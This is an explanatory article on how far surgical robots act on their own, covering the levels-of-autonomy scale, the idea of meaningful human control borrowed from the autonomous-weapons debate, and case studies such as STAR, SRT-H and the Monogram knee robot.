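# Autonomy in surgical robots and meaningful human control

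## What are surgical autonomy and meaningful human control?

A surgical robot is a powered, computer-controlled machine that holds, guides or moves instruments during an operation. Surgeons have used them since the 1990s. Most still do nothing on their own, but some carry out a step by themselves, such as cutting bone to fit an implant, while the surgeon watches. Surgical autonomy is the ability to act without a surgeon controlling every movement. Meaningful human control is the requirement that someone has the information, time, competence and power to direct the robot and to answer for what it does.

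*The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, adopts a functional definition of autonomy from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, under which a device is autonomous to the degree that it can represent its surroundings and decide how to reach a goal that somebody has set for it. Autonomy in this sense doesn't carry the moral weight it has when doctors use the word for a patient's right to decide about their own body.

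### Three ways a robot can take part

In teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot reproduces the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient. The da Vinci system, which surgeons use for keyhole operations, normally works this way. Its software scales the movements down and filters out tremor, but the plan, the decisions and the motions all come from the surgeon. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues warn in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019) that the phrase "robotic surgery" can mislead, because a teleoperated robot performs no part of the surgery by itself.

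In hand-guided assistance, the surgeon and the robot's arm hold the same instrument. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental robots that work this way. The clinician grips the drill's handpiece throughout, while the arm steadies it and limits where it can go. A virtual fixture is a software limit that guides an instrument along a path or resists its entry into a forbidden region.

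Under supervised execution, the robot moves the instrument while the surgeon monitors the robot and can correct or stop it. TSolution One, a robot for hip and knee replacement, is a clear example. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that planning software designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

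### The levels of autonomy

The usual way to rank these arrangements is a six-step scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, put forward in a two-page editorial. Carmakers already had agreed levels of driving automation and medical robotics had none, so the editorial offered one possible framework to start a discussion. Each definition runs to a few sentences. Rearranged as answers to three practical questions, they come to roughly this:

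| Level | Who plans | Who moves the instrument | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon | The surgeon, through a robot that follows commands | The surgeon, at every moment |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon | The surgeon, with mechanical guidance or resistance from the robot | The surgeon, who keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon, who chooses the task and where to do it | The robot, for that task | The surgeon, who monitors and steps in as needed |
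| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the surgeon selects or approves one | The robot, without close oversight | The surgeon, at the approval and afterwards |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot, which makes medical decisions | The robot | A qualified doctor who supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot | The robot | The scale requires nobody |

The most important change in control comes between levels 1 and 2. Up to level 1 the surgeon's control is continuous, and the work stops if the surgeon's hand stops. At level 2 control becomes discrete. The surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, the robot sews, and the surgeon acts again only to start, correct or halt it. At level 3 the robot also does part of the planning. Level 4 goes much further, and Yang and colleagues compared it to a trainee who performs the whole operation under a senior surgeon's supervision.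 They considered level 5 science fiction, but judged that some medical devices had already reached level 3, though their example was an artificial leg that adjusts to its wearer's intentions rather than a surgical robot.

The scale works better as a description of one function in one procedure than as a ranking of machines. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment, splits autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it, and monitoring the result. A robot can be strong in one of these and have no part in another. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes a design that deliberately divides the functions between robot and surgeon. The system proposes movements, tracks the state of the tissue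 and carries out small manoeuvres within safety limits, while the surgeon chooses between tasks. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* notes more generally that autonomy in surgery is rarely all-or-nothing across a whole procedure.

So a single robot can correctly be placed at several levels. Ficuciello and colleagues put STAR, an experimental robot that sews bowel, at level 2 when they discuss its stitching and at level 3 when they discuss how it plans where the stitches go.

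Other disagreements arise because authors apply the scale differently, most clearly to robots that mill bone for joint replacements. Ficuciello and colleagues class ROBODOC, an early one, at level 2 because it performs a task at a site the surgeon has designated. Lee and colleagues class TSolution One at level 3 because its software also generates a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0* calls this kind of milling a level 4 action because the robot removes tissue in a programmed sequence under supervision. That label looks too high, since the original definition reserves level 4 for robots that make medical decisions, and a robot that cuts to a plan the surgeon has validated does not make one.

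The bottom of the scale has the same problem. Yang and colleagues assign teleoperated robots to level 0, so Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi (2021), in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, find most commercial platforms there. In Lee and colleagues' version, every surgical robot is at least level 1, and they find the large majority at that level. The two reviews disagree far more about the label than about what the machines do. Lee and colleagues also caution that a level does not measure risk, which depends on the procedure. A low-level robot operating near the brainstem may be more worrying than a higher-level one that harvests hair follicles.

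### Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. In April 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, published a critique of UK policy on armed robots. The government had assured Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data was "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) welcomed the assurance, which implicitly ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but argued that the doctrine note cast doubt on it and that the government needed to spell out what it meant by human control. Article 36 held that it was clearly not enough for a human to set some of a weapon's parameters, since this would be true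 even of a fully autonomous weapon.

Article 36 listed at least three requirements for human control to be meaningful. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

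The best-known illustration followed that November in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats meeting in Geneva. It describes a hypothetical person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop in the ordinary sense, and meets the requirement of a positive action because nothing fires until they press. But they have no basis for deciding whether to press, so pressing adds nothing to what the machine has already determined.

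The memorandum did not, however, treat steering as the only form of control. It discussed existing munitions that search a chosen area and strike the first object that matches a programmed profile. The commander decides where the weapon searches but not which object it strikes, and the weapon soon strikes or disables itself. Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else might be hit. A surgeon who approves a cutting boundary before the robot starts exercises a similar kind of control.

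Article 36 had asked for control over *individual attacks*. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without those two words, which left it unclear whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The same ambiguity arises in surgery, where a surgeon might control the operation as a whole, the suturing within it, or each stitch. These require very different amounts of attention.

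Philosophers then extended the idea to other machines, such as self-driving cars. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policy-makers and designers lacked a theory of what the principle required. One of their motivating cases was the death of a driver in 2016, when a car in autonomous mode mistook a white truck for sky. They proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires that a system respond to the right human reasons, and tracing requires that its outcomes lead back to a person who can answer for them. They also argued that influence over a system is not enough for control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the morally important part. Or they may have a real causal influence but be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or not understand what the system can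 and cannot do.

The idea of meaningful human control responds to a worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which an autonomous system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says the concept's purpose is to specify the kind of control that prevents these gaps.

Meaningful human control came late to surgery because, while robots only copied a surgeon's hand movements, there was little reason to ask who was in control. In 2017 Yang and colleagues wrote that at autonomy levels 1 to 4 the treating physician remains in control "to a significant extent", but they didn't say what extent would be enough. Two years later Ficuciello and colleagues recognised this as a central question in the debate over autonomous weapons and applied that debate's vocabulary to surgery. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a co-author of their article,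 also writes on autonomous weapons. The surgical literature remains thin. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes the concept as only beginning to emerge in healthcare, and relies on Ficuciello and colleagues for its account of surgical robots. There is less doubt about who should hold control. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the wider medical literature, found only four kinds of actor in that role, and clinicians stood out among them.

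### Authority and effective control

The person with the button has formal authority, which is the right to decide, but lacks effective control, which is the ability to change the outcome in time. In teleoperation the surgeon normally has both, because the instrument goes where the surgeon moves it. Once the robot moves by itself, the surgeon can have formal authority without effective control.

Suppose a cutter advances at 5 millimetres a second towards a nerve 3 millimetres away, and the surgeon needs one second to notice the danger and press stop. By then the cutter has travelled 5 millimetres, which is 2 millimetres past the point where it reached the nerve. Although the surgeon had full authority over the robot, they had no effective control over whether it injured the nerve.

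Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, describe the same separation in military systems that a human supervises and can veto. As the machines get faster, supervision becomes a formality, while everyone can still believe that a human is in control. They add that people tend to overtrust automated decisions, and more so when their only power is to override the machine.

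A surgeon can have authority over a robot without effective control of it, and speed is not the only reason. Ficuciello and colleagues say that human control is perfunctory when the person lacks either sufficient time or a sufficient rationale for an informed judgement. A surgeon may have ten minutes to approve a cutting plan and still not know why the software prefers it to the alternatives. Conversely, an engineer standing beside the robot may be able to halt it faster than anyone else in the room, but has no right to decide how the patient's treatment should proceed.

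Authority is much easier to establish than effective control, since a rule or a design document can assign it. According to Lee and colleagues, current robots at levels 2 and 3 limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review automated actions or strategies and decide which ones the robot should execute. They think this approach may not suffice for more autonomous machines. The 2026 copilot design likewise reserves ultimate authority for the surgeon and is meant to allow an immediate override at all times. This is sensible, but whether it gives the surgeon effective control depends on how fast the robot moves, what the surgeon can see, and what happens to the tissue in the moment after the command.

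An override is a surgeon's command that replaces or cancels what the robot is doing. It often leads to a handover, the transfer of a task from robot to surgeon, or back, during an operation. Between the override and the handover, the robot needs a safe state, in which it can wait without adding to the patient's risk. Standing still can be unsafe because soft tissue shifts with every breath and heartbeat. A robot that freezes with its needle halfway through a moving bowel may tear the tissue.

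## How much can surgical robots do on their own today?

Robots in hospitals already carry out some steps of an operation by themselves. They mill bone for a new joint, harvest hair follicles and remove prostate tissue with a jet of water. Each machine does one narrow task, following a plan that a surgeon has set or approved. Operating on tissue that shifts and stretches under the instruments is much harder to automate. Robots have sewn bowel and clipped gallbladder ducts on their own, but only in animals or in organs taken from animals.

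### Robots in clinical use

Lee and colleagues made the most careful count, looking for every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They searched two FDA clearance databases and a register of device identifiers, and had 37,981 records after removing duplicates. One researcher screened the records by hand, assessed 6,445 of the underlying documents alongside manufacturers' websites, and grouped successive versions of the same machine. This left 49 robots, and the reviewers rated each one by its most autonomous function.

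Of the 49, they placed 42 (86%) at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. Four reached level 2, three reached level 3, and none went higher. The seven above level 1 are a mixed group:

| Robot and use | Level | What the robot does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance, keyhole surgery | 2 | Moves the camera |
| CorPath GRX, heart and blood vessels | 2 | Makes preset movements that help the operator steer instruments |
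| AquaBeam, prostate | 2 | Removes tissue with a waterjet, following a treatment map |
| TMINI, knee replacement | 2 | Compensates for the surgeon's hand movements so that a handheld tool keeps to the plan |
| Mona Lisa 2.0, prostate biopsy | 3 | Proposes where to take samples, then positions the needle guide and stopper |
| TSolution One, hip and knee replacement | 3 | Generates a plan for the patient and mills the bone |
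| ARTAS iX, hair transplants | 3 | Tracks follicles, adjusts for the patient's movement and lines up the tool that harvests them |

The right-hand column of this table is a better guide than the level to how much control a surgeon has given up, because a higher level does not mean that the robot does more to the patient. AquaBeam removes tissue but is at level 2, while Mona Lisa is at level 3 because it proposes a biopsy plan, although it then moves only a needle guide. TMINI is a borderline case, since the surgeon holds the tool throughout.

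In the *IEEE Spectrum* article *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, Strickland pointed out that knee replacement, laser eye surgery and hair transplants all have targets that staff can hold in place. A clamped leg bone, for example, stays where the scan showed it. If the bone's position is known at the start, the robot can follow its plan with fairly small corrections and little need to interpret visual data.

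Most of the autonomy in these machines is programmed in advance. Lee and colleagues say that it is mainly closed-loop control, in which the robot measures and corrects its own errors. Manufacturers reported machine-learning features to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots. These features helped to match the patient to the scan, move a camera or take measurements. Advertising for three more robots mentioned such features, but their FDA summaries did not.

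The review counts models of robot, so it doesn't show how many operations involve any autonomy. The da Vinci system is one of the 49 models, but hospitals own more than 10,000 da Vinci robots, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter article on surgical automation. The share of robotic operations in which the machine acts alone could be far below the 14% of models that can do so. The public evidence on how well the robots perform is also uneven. Only 19 of the 49 models were cleared with clinical test data, but these included all three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2.

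### CyberKnife and treatment without an incision

Lee and colleagues counted only machines whose instruments enter the body. This excludes radiotherapy robots such as CyberKnife, one of the clearest examples of a robot acting alone. CyberKnife's robotic arm moves a radiation source around the patient and aims narrow beams at a tumour from many directions. The clinical team chooses the target, the dose and the nearby organs to spare beforehand. The machine then delivers the dose while staff watch from outside the room and can interrupt it.

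A tumour in the lung or liver moves as the patient breathes, so a beam aimed at a fixed point would partly miss. To follow the tumour, CyberKnife uses cameras that continuously track markers on the patient's chest. It also takes X-rays at intervals, which show the tumour itself or small metal seeds that doctors have implanted near it. Software models how the tumour's movement relates to the chest's. Between X-rays, it uses the chest markers to estimate where the tumour is, and the robotic arm shifts the beam to match. The software uses each new X-ray to check the estimate and, if needed, update the model.

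No one could approve these corrections one by one, because they continue throughout every breath. Instead, the clinicians have approved a rule for following the tumour, and the robot applies it. The robot cannot change the target or the prescribed dose. The tracking works only while the chest and tumour move together as the model assumes. If a cough or a change in the patient's position breaks that relationship, the treatment has to pause.

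*Surgery 4.0* groups this kind of radiation treatment with laser eye surgery. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In both treatments, the machine does a great deal on its own but decides very little. The article rates laser eye surgery at level 4, which seems too high because, as with bone milling, the machine makes no medical decision.

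### The Monogram knee robot

Monogram Technologies, a Texas company, developed a knee-replacement robot that goes beyond the machines Lee and colleagues counted. The FDA cleared a first version in March 2025, after their search had ended. This version works from a CT scan of the patient's knee, and Zimmer Biomet (2025), the implant manufacturer that bought Monogram that October, calls it "semi-autonomous". Zimmer Biomet's chief executive, Ivan Tornos, said the purchase would put the firm on course to be the first orthopaedic company with a fully autonomous robot.

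Testing of the more autonomous version began in India. In April 2025, Monogram Technologies (2025) announced that the country's drug and device regulator had allowed it to import the system for a trial with 102 patients at several hospitals. According to MedTech Dive, the company said that July it had completed the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw on a patient at a hospital in Ahmedabad. The trial is meant to assess safety and effectiveness, with three months of follow-up.

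Zimmer Biomet (2026) said in February 2026 that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous version" was in clinical trials. The same announcement listed the new research that the company would present at the main American meeting of orthopaedic surgeons, which covered a partial knee implant, walking data from sensors and efficiency at outpatient surgery centres. None of it came from the Monogram trial. The public record therefore supports the claim that the robot has operated on at least one patient, but it doesn't yet include how accurate the cuts were, how many patients had complications or how often a surgeon had to step in. The trial's three months of follow-up will also show little about how well the implant lasts over the decades it is meant to be in use.

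On the scale of Yang and colleagues, full autonomy is level 5, where the operation requires no human at all, so a robot that a surgeon guides is not fully autonomous. Zimmer Biomet seems to use the phrase "fully autonomous" to mean that the Monogram robot makes the cuts without a hand on the saw. With Mako, a widely used knee robot, the surgeon moves the saw within a boundary. That reading would make the Monogram robot level 2 or level 3, depending on how much of the plan comes from its software. TSolution One has been milling bone without a hand on the cutter for years.

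In November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) named its general approach "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", a category of technology that the company defined by four criteria. The technology should understand what the surgeon intends, act on the surgeon's behalf, keep the surgeon in command and control, and use each patient's recovery to improve later plans. According to a footnote in the announcement, these criteria describe an aspiration and not a product.

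The company only partly explains who would set the plan. Software would analyse the patient's data, simulate the options and recommend a plan that fits the surgeon's goals. The robot would then carry out what the company calls the surgeon's plan. The surgeon would therefore be adopting a plan drafted by software, which is close to the definition of level 3.

Zimmer Biomet is much vaguer about who can stop the cut. It promises "continuous monitoring and surgeon oversight" but doesn't say whether the surgeon or the software does the monitoring. It also doesn't describe a pedal or switch, how long the saw takes to stop, or what the surgeon can do with a half-cut bone. A finished product might address all of this well, but on the third criterion, the company currently asserts that the surgeon has control without giving anyone a way to test the claim.

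The company's slogan is that technology should transfer the surgeon's burden and not the surgeon's control. This distinction is reasonable for planning or paperwork, but it is harder to draw for the cut itself, because holding the saw is both the work and the means of control. A surgeon who lets go can no longer feel resistance and ease off. Something else has to replace that, such as a good view of the cut, a boundary on the saw's movement, or a fast way to stop it.

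### STAR and the sewing of bowel

Bowel can't be clamped in place like a leg bone. It slides, swells and changes shape whenever the needle pulls on it, so a plan made before the first stitch may be wrong by the second. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the first serious attempt to deal with this problem in a living animal. It performs anastomosis, the joining of two cut ends of bowel, which requires stitches that are evenly spaced and tight enough to prevent leaks.

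The first major study, *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, appeared in 2016 and used open surgery, with the bowel exposed. People first placed fluorescent markers at several points on the bowel. According to Optics & Photonics News, a ring of lights on the robot made the markers glow in near-infrared, so a special camera could detect them even when blood or other tissue made the ordinary view unclear. A second camera built a three-dimensional picture of the area. A program used both cameras' images to plan where each stitch should go, following rules that the team had taken from surgeons' best practice. The robot then sewed, and the program adjusted the plan as the tissue moved.

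The researchers tested STAR's stitching ex vivo, on tissue removed from the body, and in vivo, on living pigs under anaesthetic. STAR's stitches were more consistent and leaked less under pressure than those of experienced surgeons given the same tasks.

However, Strickland reports that the researchers intervened in about 40% of the trials, for instance by holding the thread, and that STAR finished the other 60% by itself. The team argued that sharing the work this way would suit a real operating room. That is a fair description of how people might use the robot, but the help weakens the comparison with surgeons, because some of the winning results came from a robot and a person working together.

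Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington who was not involved in the study, called it a breakthrough but raised two objections. The robot's vision depended on markers that people had to place, and the task didn't justify such elaborate equipment because surgeons often join bowel with a stapler, which takes seconds. The team replied that it had chosen the task to prove that a robot could handle soft tissue at all. The stapler objection is about usefulness and doesn't undermine that proof. The need for markers is more damaging to the claim of autonomy, because deciding where the edges of the bowel are is a large part of the surgeon's job.

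By 2022 the team had moved to keyhole surgery, which is harder because the camera and instruments must work through small openings. The researchers used NVIDIA chips, and the company's blog post *Autonomous robot improves surgical precision using AI* describes a neural network that found tissue landmarks in the camera images. A person still had to approve the suture plan. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review that places STAR at level 3, describes this approval as the only human input the robot needs.

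The 2022 study involved four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that STAR placed the needle, spaced the stitches and judged the depth of each bite more consistently than expert surgeons. The researchers also measured leak pressure, how open the bowel remained and how long the work took. The main comparison favoured the robot, including over surgeons who used a teleoperated system.

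The share of stitches that STAR placed correctly at the first attempt gives a better idea of how independent it was. In the later live-animal tests, this was 66.28%, with an average of 0.34 corrections per stitch, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. About a third of the stitches therefore needed correction, and one correction was nearly always enough.

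This is compatible with the robot's good results in comparisons with surgeons, since a robot can make a false start and still leave a neat row of stitches. But the figure matters for control because each false start may require somebody to decide whether to let the robot try again. A supervisor could expect about seven false starts on a join of twenty stitches. Four animals are also too few to show how often something rare and serious would happen.

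### SRT-H and the gallbladder

STAR's designers wrote the rules of suturing into its software, whereas SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) learned from examples. SRT-H runs on a da Vinci robot with ordinary colour cameras and without fluorescent markers. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on part of a cholecystectomy, the removal of a gallbladder. The team included Axel Krieger, one of STAR's developers.

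The system consists of two learned policies. A learned policy is a program, trained on demonstrations or in simulation, that turns camera images and information about the robot into movements or instructions. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. It outputs the next step in plain language (such as placing the second clip on the left tube), a yes-or-no judgement on whether something needs correcting, and a corrective instruction (such as moving the right arm to the right). The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the judgement is yes, and the next step otherwise. It combines this instruction with the views from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of arm movement at a time.

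To train the policies, the team recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders. This gave between 16,000 and 18,000 short demonstrations, depending on the count. In some of them, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. A policy trained only on good surgery would have no examples to follow after a mistake.

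Recovery matters because errors compound over a long task. The test procedure had 17 steps. A robot that got each step right 99% of the time, but could not recover from a failure, would complete all 17 only about 84% of the time. SRT-H completed every step on all eight test gallbladders without human correction, though it had seen none of them in training. The videos show it making mistakes and fixing them. In one, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and a corrective instruction redirects it to a single tube. In others, the clip applier overshoots or the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the robot tries again.

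*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but chose the right correction from 18 kinds of movement only 70% of the time. The robot probably succeeded anyway because a poor correction lasts only a few seconds before the policy reassesses the scene. This works well for mistakes such as a misplaced gripper, but it doesn't protect against those completed in an instant, such as cutting the wrong tube.

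In this experiment, "without human intervention" meant that nobody guided the robot's movements. The robot still stopped by itself at certain points so that people could load new clips or swap the clip applier for the cutter, as a nurse normally would. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments less than an expert surgeon did, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. The team had altered the instruments for this comparison so that they would not clip or cut, which allowed the robot and the surgeon to perform the motions on the same tissue.

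The most serious limit is that the gallbladders were ex vivo, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and no other organs got in the way. The robot also did only the clipping and cutting. In a complete operation, the surgeon must first dissect the tissue around the duct and the artery until both are clearly visible, and must free the gallbladder from the liver after cutting them. These other steps are long. When a surgeon removed a live pig's gallbladder in a 2026 study, the clipping stage took about 4 of the 56 minutes. The surgeon also works out which tube is which during the first dissection, so SRT-H started after the most consequential identification had been made.

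Eight successes are also limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed one time in four would still have about a 10% chance of completing eight in a row. A later experiment gives a hint that the policy isn't perfect. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) compared a single-camera version of the policy on the real robot and in a simulator, with three attempts at each of three gallbladder tasks. The real and simulated outcomes matched closely, but they included one failed attempt to place the third clip. This version may be weaker than the original because it had fewer cameras.

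Krieger told the radio programme Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand. No one intervened in the eight runs, so the experiment did not test this, and it gives no evidence about how quickly a surgeon would notice a bad decision or how safely they could take over halfway through placing a clip. The robot's use of plain language may help, since a supervisor can read what it is about to attempt and correct it by speaking.

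### A humanoid surgeon with no autonomy

A robot's appearance is a poor guide to how much it does by itself. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, used a small human-shaped robot, the commercially available Unitree G1, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robot stood at the bedside and held surgical instruments made for human hands. In pictures, it looks like the most autonomous machine in this field.

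A senior surgeon made every movement from a console, wearing a headset that showed the view from inside the pig and moving two handles that the robot's arms followed. The software's one demanding job was to calculate how each wrist should move so that the instrument pivoted at the small opening in the pig's abdomen without dragging on it. This translates the surgeon's movements and involves no choice about the operation, so it belongs at level 0 on the original scale, or level 1 on Lee and colleagues' version.

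People also did much of the other work. A human assistant handled the camera and held tissue aside most of the time, although a second humanoid took over briefly in the first operation. The surgical team placed the clips by hand because no suitable clip applier existed for the robot. The surgeon and the engineers decided when to pause, which they had to do often. The team positioned or recalibrated the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second.

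Both operations succeeded, with some minor bleeding and spilled bile in the second. The surgeon's time at the console fell from about 56 minutes to 32. But the robot lagged behind the surgeon's hands by about 156 milliseconds, its motors sometimes overheated, and the four team members who rated its readiness for clinical use gave it an average of 2.5 out of 5. In a bench test where surgeons moved pegs around a board, they took an average of 560 seconds with the humanoid, 118 with a da Vinci, and 878 with manual instruments.

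The study is good evidence that a general-purpose robot might one day make teleoperated surgery cheaper, but it doesn't show whether a machine can decide where to cut. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave more autonomous tasks to future work.

### Has a learned policy operated on a human patient?

Robots already remove soft tissue from people without a surgeon guiding each movement. AquaBeam, for example, does this in the prostate by following a map drawn up for each patient. A learned policy like SRT-H instead generates its movements from camera images, and its designers can't list in advance what it will do. There is no good evidence that such a policy has yet operated on soft tissue in a human patient.

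*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. The review isn't an ideal source, because it also suggests that the 6% of FDA-cleared robots at level 3 can suture or handle tissue, when those three robots mill bone, take biopsies and harvest hair. Its finding of no clinical investigations is too broad if it covers bone, given the Monogram trial in India, but for learned policies and soft tissue it agrees with what researchers were claiming later in the year.

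*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) makes the most useful of these later claims. A learned policy completed an appendix removal in three of four live rabbits, and the researchers believed this was the first time a learned policy had fired an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts and seals with electric current, in any living body. If they were right, no learned policy had used one on a person before September 2026. A policy could have operated on a patient with other instruments, or later in 2026, but such a large step would probably have been reported.

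Robots may be able to control the camera for a whole operation before they can perform one. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, also from September 2026, describes a system that controlled the surgeon's view throughout whole soft-tissue operations in vivo. Compared with a human assistant, it gave a better view and reduced people's workload. Unlike SRT-H, such a system must follow the entire operation, but it doesn't cut anything. If it points the camera at the wrong place, the surgeon can see the mistake at once and will usually have time to correct it.

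## What must the surgeon do at each level of autonomy?

The 2019 article by Ficuciello and colleagues gives the most detailed account of a surgeon's duties at each level. It starts from the test of perfunctory control. Under this test, a surgeon has no meaningful control if they merely validate what the robot does, without enough grounds and time to make an informed judgement and act on it.

The duties fall on people because nobody can sensibly blame or punish a robot. Ficuciello and colleagues consider how these duties guide what surgeons train for and attend to during an operation, and how they help settle who was at fault if something goes wrong. A surgeon who neglected to supervise the robot may be responsible for harm that better supervision might have prevented. If the surgeon can show that they carried out every duty, they have a defence, and the blame may pass to somebody else.

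The scheme has changed little since 2019. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) repeated the duties nearly unchanged in a chapter about the use of AI in courts. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) again describe the surgeon's duties level by level and adjust them to the task, the surroundings and the robot's skills. They cite emergency surgery as well as microsurgery as reasons to extend autonomy, and acknowledge that in both, what benefits the patient may conflict with human control.

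### The duties from level 0 to level 3

At level 0, the robot's design keeps the surgeon in control. A teleoperated robot moves only when the surgeon does, and its software scales movements or filters out tremor to bring the result closer to what the surgeon intended. The surgeon can see whether the instrument is moving as intended and compensate if it isn't. Control is slightly more limited in microsurgery. The surgeon still directs the movement, but the robot may scale a large hand movement down to a sub-millimetre one that no unaided hand could make, so the surgeon might not be able to finish the operation by hand if the robot failed.

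At level 1, the robot can oppose the surgeon's intended movements. For example, if a surgeon deliberately pushes a drill towards a region that a virtual fixture protects, the arm resists. Ficuciello and colleagues therefore require that the surgeon be able to override the robot's corrections. To do so, the surgeon needs to know that the fixture is acting, have some idea why, and have time to respond.

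How closely the surgeon must check the virtual fixture depends on who or what drew its boundary. A surgeon who marked a nerve on the scan that morning knows what the boundary protects. If a learned program placed the boundary, it may be slightly wrong in ways that nobody can predict for a particular patient, so the surgeon has to assess the fixture's corrections more often. Ficuciello and colleagues don't say how easy the override should be. This is difficult to decide because a fixture exists partly to catch slips of the hand, and if the surgeon could override it just by pushing harder, a slip might override it too.

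Lee and colleagues' version of the scale puts teleoperated robots at level 1 and divides that level into passive support, which doesn't greatly interfere with the surgeon's intended movement, and active guidance, such as limits on motion. Ficuciello and colleagues draw almost exactly the same line between level 0 and level 1. The surgeon's duties depend more on whether the robot can resist the surgeon's movements than on its level number.

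At level 2 the surgeon chooses a task, takes their hands away, and must monitor the robot as it carries out the task and intervene promptly if necessary. Since this control is discrete, the surgeon repeatedly judges whether the work is going well and decides whether to leave it alone. This is a different skill from operating. Surgeons get constant feedback from their own hands when they sew, but here they have to recognise mistakes in movements they aren't making.

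At level 3 the robot generates strategies and the surgeon must decide competently whether to approve them. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, this requires the surgeon to understand the reasons for the strategies, compare their merits, and decide in time. Their examples include CyberKnife, whose treatment plans a clinician reviews before any radiation, and NeuroMate, a brain surgery robot that plans an instrument's path from scans. The surgeon must still monitor the robot as it carries out the approved plan.

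Comparison may be the hardest of the three requirements to meet. The definition of level 3 allows a robot to select one strategy and ask the surgeon to approve it. A surgeon who sees only one plan can compare it only with the plan they would have made themselves. That is a good check as long as surgeons still make plans regularly, but it will weaken if they stop.

Ficuciello and colleagues also worry about where strategies come from. Programs currently learn from strategies that surgeons devised, so their proposals should look familiar. Later programs might learn mostly from robots' own strategies and how the patients fared. A proposal could then be excellent but unlike anything the surgeon was taught. They suggest that robots may need to explain their strategies, but leave open what kind of explanation would be enough. They also want training to counter surgeons' tendency to trust a robot's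 proposal over their own judgement.

### Why the level does not settle the duty

*On Healthcare Robots* (2021) objects to Yang and colleagues' description of higher autonomy as less human oversight, because it suggests that surgery is heading towards operating rooms without people. Staff would still choose the robot's task and path, configure the machine and position the patient. The duties in the 2019 scheme support this objection, since a surgeon at level 3 has to understand much more than one at level 1, despite moving their hands less.

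Ficuciello and colleagues go further and argue that two robots at the same level can require very different supervision. They distinguish what the robot does, where it does it, and how:

- **What** is the function the robot performs, such as enforcing a boundary, carrying out a task or drawing up a plan.
- **Where** is the part of the body, and above all whether it is rigid bone or moving soft tissue.
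- **How** is the skill the robot relies on, which may be a fixed program, a rule for adapting to changes, or behaviour learned from examples.

In their account, most of the variation within levels 1 and 3 comes from the "how", and most of the variation within level 2 comes from the "where". They make much less use of the "what", which mostly repeats information already given by the level. The "what" is richer in the weapons version of these distinctions. Amoroso and Tamburrini use it to include whether an attack is offensive or defensive and whether it targets people or objects, so it covers the stakes as well as the function.

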